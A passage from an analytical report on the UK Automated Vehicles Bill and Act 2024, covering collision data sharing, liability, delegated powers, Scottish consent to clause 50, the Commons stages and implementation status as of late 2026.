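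For now, a company can choose an ordinary taxi, private hire or bus licence, with the protections attached to it. Under the full scheme, the government expects to bar no-user-in-charge (NUIC) operators from running passenger services without a permit. Clause 83 would then apply to almost every driverless passenger service, and the permit conditions would matter much more.

### Who learns what after a collision

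Suppose a commuter's car hits a motorcyclist near a motorway exit, a few seconds after issuing a transition demand. Several people will want to know whether the car or the commuter was driving, and the best evidence is in the car's records.

The bill did not list what a car must record. Lord Davies said that authorisation requirements would later cover the recording, retention and sharing of data. Four clauses governed who could obtain the information and what they could do with it:

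- Clause 14 allowed ministers to make companies collect information and share it, including with insurers.
- Clause 22 allowed the regulator to use what it learned while investigating one company in its investigations of any other.
- Clause 42 made it an offence for recipients to pass the information on, or to use it for a new purpose, unless regulations or another law allowed it.
- Clause 88 set similar rules for information that companies share under a passenger permit.

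Clause 88 gives a defence to a recipient of data who reasonably believed that the disclosure was lawful. Lord Tunnicliffe complained of "such a weak defence for giving away my data". The maximum penalty is a fine.

The motorcyclist's claim goes to the car's insurer. If the car was driving itself, the insurer pays under the 2018 Act and can then try to recover the money from the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE). The insurer therefore needs to know whether the self-driving feature was on, when the transition demand began and ended, and when the commuter took control. The ASDE, which the insurer may want to sue, is the company most likely to hold those records.

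Grahame Morris, a Labour MP, asked at second reading in the Commons whether insurers would have access to this data. Mark Harper, the Transport Secretary, replied that the bill "will ensure that the data can be shared". That was accurate but limited, since clause 14 allowed ministers to require sharing but did not oblige them to. Insurers had already lobbied to make sharing mandatory. Sir Greg Knight, a Conservative, asked whether journey records might be used in divorce cases or employment tribunals. Harper said that the usual data laws would apply.

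### The presumption of liability

Two amendments in the Lords committee would have spared victims from having to prove that a car was driving itself. Lord Davies said victims would not need to prove this, because the insurer would handle the claim whoever was driving. This is mostly right, but the 2018 Act removes the need to prove fault only if the car was driving itself. If a person was driving, someone must usually show that the person drove badly. So if the person made no mistake, the victim may need the car's records to show that it was driving itself and get any compensation.

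A presumption of liability would have gone further, treating the automated vehicle as responsible unless someone showed otherwise. Lord Davies rejected the idea in committee, and Lord Berkeley revived it at report as amendment 34. The minister objected that it would apply even when the self-driving feature was off, which would be unfair to an owner who never used it. This was a sound objection to the drafting, but a narrower amendment could have met it.

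He also feared that it would encourage other road users to take risks. This seems less convincing, because few people would step in front of a car to get an easier insurance claim. Germany and the Netherlands already make motorists liable to pedestrians and cyclists in many collisions without proof of fault. Lord Berkeley admitted that his amendment was not a solution and did not press it. The government promised to keep talking to insurers.

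### Commercial secrets and personal data

Baroness Bowles treated data as property. Parallel Parliament records that she asked at second reading whether insurers should get valuable driving data free when only some of them had helped pay for the technology.

Clause 42 offered some protection to the small suppliers Baroness Bowles was worried about. Regulations under it would not authorise a disclosure that harmed someone's commercial interests unless the regulations provided otherwise or the person disclosing the information reasonably thought it necessary. She pointed out that once ministers made sharing with insurers compulsory, the exception would override the protection. She proposed fair and reasonable compensation.

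Lord Davies refused, saying that companies would know about the duty to share before they applied for authorisation and so could not expect to treat the information as confidential or give it a market value. This is a fair answer to a manufacturer that chooses to apply, but a small supplier has no say in the application and may have signed its contract years earlier.

Baroness Bowles then raised patents. The government can use a patented invention without the owner's permission but normally has to pay, and she argued that not paying would breach international treaties. Trade secrets were perhaps a better example, since they lose their value as soon as someone discloses them, while patents are already public. Lord Davies had no immediate answer and promised to write to her.

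Baroness Brinton was concerned about the privacy of people in the car. She told the committee that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had been clear that the sector needed extra provision. She wanted privacy built in by default because general data law might be inadequate for vehicles that recorded so much. Amendments in the same group would have required the department to report on personal data and consult the Commissioner, and would have created a separate body to oversee how that data was used.

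The minister answered that the Commissioner already reported to Parliament each year and that ministers had to consult the office on relevant legislation. He rejected some peers' proposal to remove clause 42, saying that without it companies might use personal data more widely by claiming a "legitimate interest". He also said that when an owner sells a car, users should delete any data they have linked to it, as they would with a mobile phone.

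At report, Baroness Bowles's amendment 29 would have replaced "does" with "must" in clause 95, which preserves existing data protection law. She wanted to make certain that nothing in the bill overrode that law. Lord Davies said that "does" was the correct legal form and had the same effect. He also said that the bill did not enable ministers to contravene data or intellectual property law, including under treaties, a much firmer statement than his usual "we intend".

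However, he also explained that data protection law allows Parliament to create new purposes for using personal data if they are proportionate and in the public interest. The law would still apply, but regulations under the bill could change what was lawful. Passengers' privacy therefore depends heavily on those regulations.

Lord Liddle had said Labour would support Baroness Bowles in a vote if the minister's reply was unsatisfactory. Parallel Parliament's extracts show only one division that day, on the advisory council, and the government kept its wording.

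### The data rules made since

The 2026 permit regulations contain the first detailed rules on sharing data. Information about routes, fares and live vehicle locations can be shared with anyone. Ambulance, fire and police services can share information with each other that helps them deal with incidents, a change the government made after consultation. The Secretary of State can publish factual information about safety incidents if that is in the public interest, and can give permit data to the police, prosecutors and courts.

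Insurers are not on the list, although nine of them replied to the consultation. Insurers asked for prompt access to incident data, and some wanted the permit conditions to require it. The Department for Transport decided not to require this and left it to contracts between insurers and their customers. This may work well enough for a robotaxi company, because an insurer can refuse to cover a fleet that will not share its records. It would work less well for a commuter, who buys the insurance but does not control the manufacturer's data.

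Collisions in the driverless pilots have a separate reporting system. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), vehicles should record data on their safety performance. Companies should notify government officials within 24 hours of learning of a reportable event, such as a collision, and send them a fuller report within 30 days. These duties are conditions of the special order that allows each vehicle on the road.

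The government has not yet made the rules for privately owned cars under clause 14. In 2025 it issued a call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, to help it prepare the remaining regulations. Until it makes them, the insurer of a privately owned car has no specific right under the Act to data showing whether the person or the car was driving.

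## Ministers' powers, devolved consent and the Commons stages

The missing data rules for private cars are typical of the bill, which contained 35 powers to fill in the details later. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Bill*, a memorandum to peers from November 2023, argued that an Act could not set technical conditions for vehicles as different as airport shuttles and long-distance lorries. For example, a car on a motorway may have to react to overhead gantries, while a self-driving bus may need to recognise someone flagging it down. The memorandum also said that ministers already regulate ordinary vehicles in this way.

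The department also published 20 policy scoping notes on how it meant to use the main powers (UK government, *Automated Vehicles Bill*, 2024). The notes helped peers follow the bill but were not binding.

### What the Delegated Powers Committee objected to

The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, a cross-party group of peers, checks every bill for powers that go too far or escape proper scrutiny. Its *3rd Report of Session 2023–24* (2023) did not comment on most of the 35 powers in the Automated Vehicles Bill but objected to those over fines, type approval and the user-in-charge.

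Ministers could set the maximum fine for an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE), a no-user-in-charge (NUIC) operator or a permit holder by the negative procedure, under which regulations stand unless either House rejects them. The department cited the Competition Act 1998 and the Enterprise Act 2002 as precedents. The committee pointed out that both Acts contain a ceiling that ministers cannot exceed, which the department had not mentioned. It wanted the bill either to include ceilings too or to drop the powers. The maximum matters because it determines whether a fine would deter the companies, some of which belong to groups as large as Google's parent.

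The government made a partial concession at report stage on 6 February 2024. Its amendment 33 requires both Houses to approve regulations that set maximum penalties. Neither House can amend the regulations, so members must accept or reject them as a whole.

Clause 91 allowed ministers to make the type approval rules "more suitable" for automated vehicles. Most of these rules came from European Union law and, unusually for secondary legislation, include criminal offences. The committee noticed that ministers could apparently create new crimes and set their penalties without a vote in Parliament. The department's memorandum had not mentioned this, and the committee asked peers to press the minister for an explanation.

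Its remaining objection was to clause 50. This was the bill's only Henry VIII power, a power to amend Acts of Parliament by regulations.

### What clause 50 was for

The user-in-charge's immunity under clause 47 covers only the way the vehicle is driven, so every existing traffic offence has to be classified as covered or not. Speeding is clearly covered, and driving without insurance clearly is not. Dangerous driving is harder to classify because a person can commit it either by driving badly or by driving a car that is in a dangerous state.

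Clause 50 allowed the Secretary of State to make regulations "changing or clarifying whether, how or in what circumstances" a traffic law applies to the user-in-charge. The department expected cars to become better at diagnosing their own faults, in which case ministers might move some responsibility for roadworthiness from the user-in-charge to the ASDE. The two Law Commissions had recommended a power of this kind.

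Anthony Browne, the minister in the Commons, defended clause 50 in committee on 19 March, as Hansard's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords] (Second sitting)* (2024) records. He said there were thousands of traffic offences, all written for cars with a human driver, and that without the clause the government would have to change thousands of pieces of legislation. This overstates the role of the clause, which was for doubtful cases and later changes. Clause 47 already covered most offences in general words, and the bill separately exempted users-in-charge from the most serious driving offences.

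Regulations that amended an Act would need a vote in both Houses, but those that amended other legislation would not. The Delegated Powers Committee objected that this exception covered amendments to regulations that both Houses had originally had to approve. The department had already argued in its memorandum that the power might be needed to amend local traffic orders, for which a vote in Parliament would be impractical. That is a good reason to treat traffic orders differently, but it does not explain why the exception had to cover everything else. The procedure was the same when the bill reached the Commons.

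### Why Edinburgh objected

Clause 50 allowed ministers to change laws, including Acts of the Scottish Parliament and of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. By convention, Westminster does not normally legislate on devolved matters without a legislative consent motion from the legislature concerned. The UK and Scottish governments agreed that the bill needed Scottish consent for the passenger permit scheme and the duty to report incidents, but disagreed about whether it needed consent for the user-in-charge provisions.

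UK ministers relied on the Scotland Act 1998, which reserves most of the subject matter of the Road Traffic Act 1988 to Westminster. In their view, this reservation covered the use of automated vehicles on roads, and any effect on Scottish offences was "incidental".

In response, the Scottish government argued that the 1988 Act deals with minimum standards for the safe construction and use of vehicles, not every rule about using them. It also argued that removing liability for Scottish offences could not be incidental, because the whole purpose of these clauses was to remove or clarify liability for offences. Both arguments appear in the *Report on the Legislative Consent Memorandum and Supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum* by the Scottish Parliament's Net Zero, Energy and Transport Committee.

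Both governments could cite the Law Commissions' report. The commissioners had written that the immunity would cover both reserved and devolved offences, which supports the Scottish government's legal position. In Scotland, for instance, motorway speed limits are devolved. But the commissioners also thought the public would not understand an immunity that depended on whether each offence was reserved or devolved, and UK ministers relied heavily on that point. The Scottish government agreed that the immunity should be uniform, but wanted UK ministers to have to ask for its consent, or at least consult it, before they changed Scottish law.

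Members of the Scottish Parliament asked whether clause 50 could lead to different bus-lane fines for automated and ordinary cars. A Scottish government official said that this was "exactly what clause 50 could do". Another suggested that a UK minister could alter a low-emission zone. Browne later answered that the clause concerned only who was liable for breaking a rule, not the rule itself. On that reading, a minister could excuse the user-in-charge from a low-emission penalty but could not abolish the zone. The concern about fines is harder to dismiss because the power also covers "how" a law applies.

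The UK government had also created some of the trouble. Its memorandum said that the affirmative procedure would let the Scottish Parliament and the Senedd "closely scrutinise" regulations that amended their legislation, but the bill gave them no means of doing so. The Scottish Parliament's Delegated Powers and Law Reform Committee pointed out the contradiction in its March report, *Legislative Consent Memorandum and Supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum*. The committee had written to the UK government about it on 28 February but had not received a reply by the time it reported.

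Harper (2024), the Transport Secretary, replied on 21 March that the passage was never meant to suggest formal scrutiny in Edinburgh or Cardiff. He said it meant that a debate at Westminster would give the public more opportunity to scrutinise the regulations. This is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's wording. Gavin Newlands of the Scottish National Party (SNP) had found a similar statement in the scoping notes that regulations amending Scottish or Welsh Acts would go before the legislature that had passed them.

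The Welsh government did not think the user-in-charge clauses needed its consent. Policing and criminal justice are not devolved in Wales, whereas in Scotland they mostly are.

### The vote, the consent motions and the assurance

In the Commons committee, Newlands proposed three amendments to clause 50. Amendment 9 would have excluded devolved legislation from the clause, amendment 7 would have required the devolved governments' written consent, and amendment 8 would have given their ministers the same power. He argued that drivers already cope with different laws, since someone with 70 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood can drive legally in England but breaks the law by driving into Scotland. Browne replied that the clause had nothing to do with alcohol limits.

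Labour supported Newlands, who asked for a vote only on amendment 9 and lost by 10 votes to 5. Browne had promised at second reading to meet him about the clause, but they had not managed to meet before the committee dealt with it.

The Scottish Parliament agreed to its consent motion on 16 April. The motion's text, in *Automated Vehicles Bill* (Fairlie, 2024), lists "clauses 46 to 49 and 51", so clause 50 is the only user-in-charge clause from which it withholds consent. The Scottish government had drafted the same list in February, so later talks had not changed its position. The Senedd agreed to its motion on 23 April, according to the timeline in Hansard.

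Clause 50 did not change between the committee vote and the end of the Commons stages, but ministers gave a firmer assurance. After the committee finished, Browne met Newlands and the Scottish transport secretary, Fiona Hyslop, and sent a letter of assurance. Hansard's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords]* (2024) records that he repeated the letter's main promise in the Commons on 1 May, saying the government would "always consult" the Scottish government and the other devolved administrations before using the power.

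Newlands had tabled one amendment to put that duty to consult into the bill and another to require consent. He said he expected a change of government within about six months, and warned that Browne's pledges could not bind the next minister. Neither amendment went to a vote. "Always consult" is much firmer than "we intend", but it is only a promise, and consultation would not give Edinburgh a veto. Westminster passed clause 50 without Scottish consent, which it can lawfully do.

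### Six sittings to spare

The bill passed easily through the Commons. Labour, the SNP and the Liberal Democrats all supported it at second reading on 5 March. Louise Haigh, Labour's transport spokeswoman, mainly regretted what it left out, including any plan for people whose driving jobs might disappear. Iain Stewart, the Conservative chair of the Transport Committee, hoped the bill would become law before the general election.

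Some MPs asked about practical problems, according to Hansard's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords]* (2024). Clive Efford, a Labour member, asked whether the software would protect the person in the car or a child crossing the road if it could not protect both. Harper said that ministers would consult on the safety principles but could not legislate for every circumstance. Alexander Stafford, a Conservative, asked who would be liable if an owner modified the car. Harper thought that the rules would have to specify which changes were allowed and that owners would be able to make very few.

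Grahame Morris raised the issue of victims of uninsured automated vehicles. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hit by uninsured drivers, believed the bill needed an amendment to cover these victims. Browne agreed in committee that there was a loophole but thought the department could close it without an Act.

The Public Bill Committee had eight sittings available between 19 March and 18 April but used only two, both on the first day, and finished before 4pm. Labour's Bill Esterson joked that the chairs had possibly spoken for longer than the members.

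Hansard lists seven written submissions, from Cycling UK, the law firm Shoosmiths, the all-party parliamentary group on self-driving vehicles, the technology trade association techUK, and the companies Starship Technologies, Waymo and Oxa. techUK wanted the bill to pass without further amendment, and Waymo supported the bill and the changes made in the Lords. No union, insurer or disability charity is on the list, although MPs cited the views of the Trades Union Congress and Guide Dogs in debate. The call for evidence had gone out only 13 days earlier, and respondents would have had more time if the committee had sat until April.

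The report stage and third reading on 1 May took about 45 minutes. MPs discussed data, accessibility and the advisory council again, but did not hold a division.

### The pavement robots

Starship's small robots carry groceries and parcels along pavements in places such as Milton Keynes and Leeds. Motor Transport reported that the company had already asked the Transport Committee for a national framework, and for local councils to decide where robots could operate until one existed. In its evidence on the bill, Starship warned that the lack of regulation could affect investment.

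Simon Lightwood, a Labour member of the bill committee, took up the company's case. Hansard's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords] (First sitting)* (2024) records him citing council surveys in Leeds and Cambridge that showed 75% to 93% approval of the service. He also complained of "crossed wires" between the Lords and Commons ministers over whether the bill covered the robots. Morris understood from Browne that the bill did not cover them, and worried that the robots would obstruct or injure blind pedestrians.

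Browne wrote to Esterson on 15 April to clarify the position. His letter described a broad class of "micro vehicles", which could be anything smaller than a small hatchback, and said that the bill covered all "road vehicles". It did little to settle whether this included pavement robots. Lord Davies had told peers that a road includes its pavement, so a pavement robot might well count as a road vehicle.

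The question remained open after the Act passed. In a 2025 ministerial letter, *Lord Hendy to Baroness Boycott on pavement robots*, Hendy thought the robots were probably "mechanically propelled vehicles" and might also be motor vehicles, but noted that no court had tested whether their use was legal. Living Streets (2026), a pedestrian charity, pointed to another obstacle, the Highways Act 1835, which bans driving carriages on footways. In June 2026, when Lightwood was himself a transport minister, it asked the Transport Secretary to state the legal basis for the robots' operation.

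### The 11 Commons amendments

The government proposed all the changes that the Commons made. Several involve traffic commissioners, the independent regulators who license lorry and bus operators and may take on some work under the Act.

| Commons amendments | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | Adds Welsh ministers to the authorities that may have to report incidents |
| 2 and 10 | Let fees cover the traffic commissioners' costs |
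| 3, 4 and 11 | Specify which public fund receives the commissioners' fees and penalties |
| 5 to 8 | Let Welsh ministers require digital information about traffic restrictions in Wales |
| 9 | Removes the Lords' "privilege amendment" |

Amendment 9 was a formality. The Commons claims the sole right to decide on taxes and public spending, but a bill that starts in the Lords may still involve both. Peers therefore add a sentence declaring that the bill imposes no charge on the people or on public funds. This was untrue of a bill with many fees and fines, and nobody expected the sentence to stay in the bill. MPs authorised the charges and spending by separate resolutions on 5 March, and the committee deleted the sentence two weeks later.

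The Lords agreed to all 11 amendments without a vote on 8 May. In the debate (Hansard, *Commons Amendments*), Baroness Bowles regretted that ministers had not changed their position on accessibility or personal data. Lord Liddle still wanted an advisory council but was pleased with the safety standard.

The bill received Royal Assent on 20 May. Two days later the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, called a general election for 4 July. If the bill had still been before Parliament, it would have had to compete for the few days left before dissolution, when any bill that has not passed is lost.

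### What is in force, and when the rest is due

Ministers decide when each part of the Act comes into force, so most of it did not take effect at Royal Assent. In late 2026 the main part in use is the passenger permit scheme, which the government brought forward so that companies could run pilot services before the rest was ready.

The vehicle authorisation system is not yet working because it first needs the statement of safety principles. Without an authorised vehicle there can be no user-in-charge, so the immunity does not yet protect anyone and section 50 (clause 50 of the Bill) has had no practical effect.

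On 8 May 2024, Lord Davies told peers that he expected to consult on misleading marketing later that year and on the safety principles in 2025. The marketing consultation opened in June 2025, under the new government. On the safety principles, the department got no further than its call for evidence that year.

He gave no date for the detailed rules on authorisation and operator licensing, though Browne had told MPs in March 2024 to expect consultations "over the next two years". When the Act passed, the department announced that self-driving vehicles could be on British roads by 2026. The permit scheme makes that possible for pilot taxi and bus services, but private owners will have to wait for the full system, which the government now expects in the second half of 2027.
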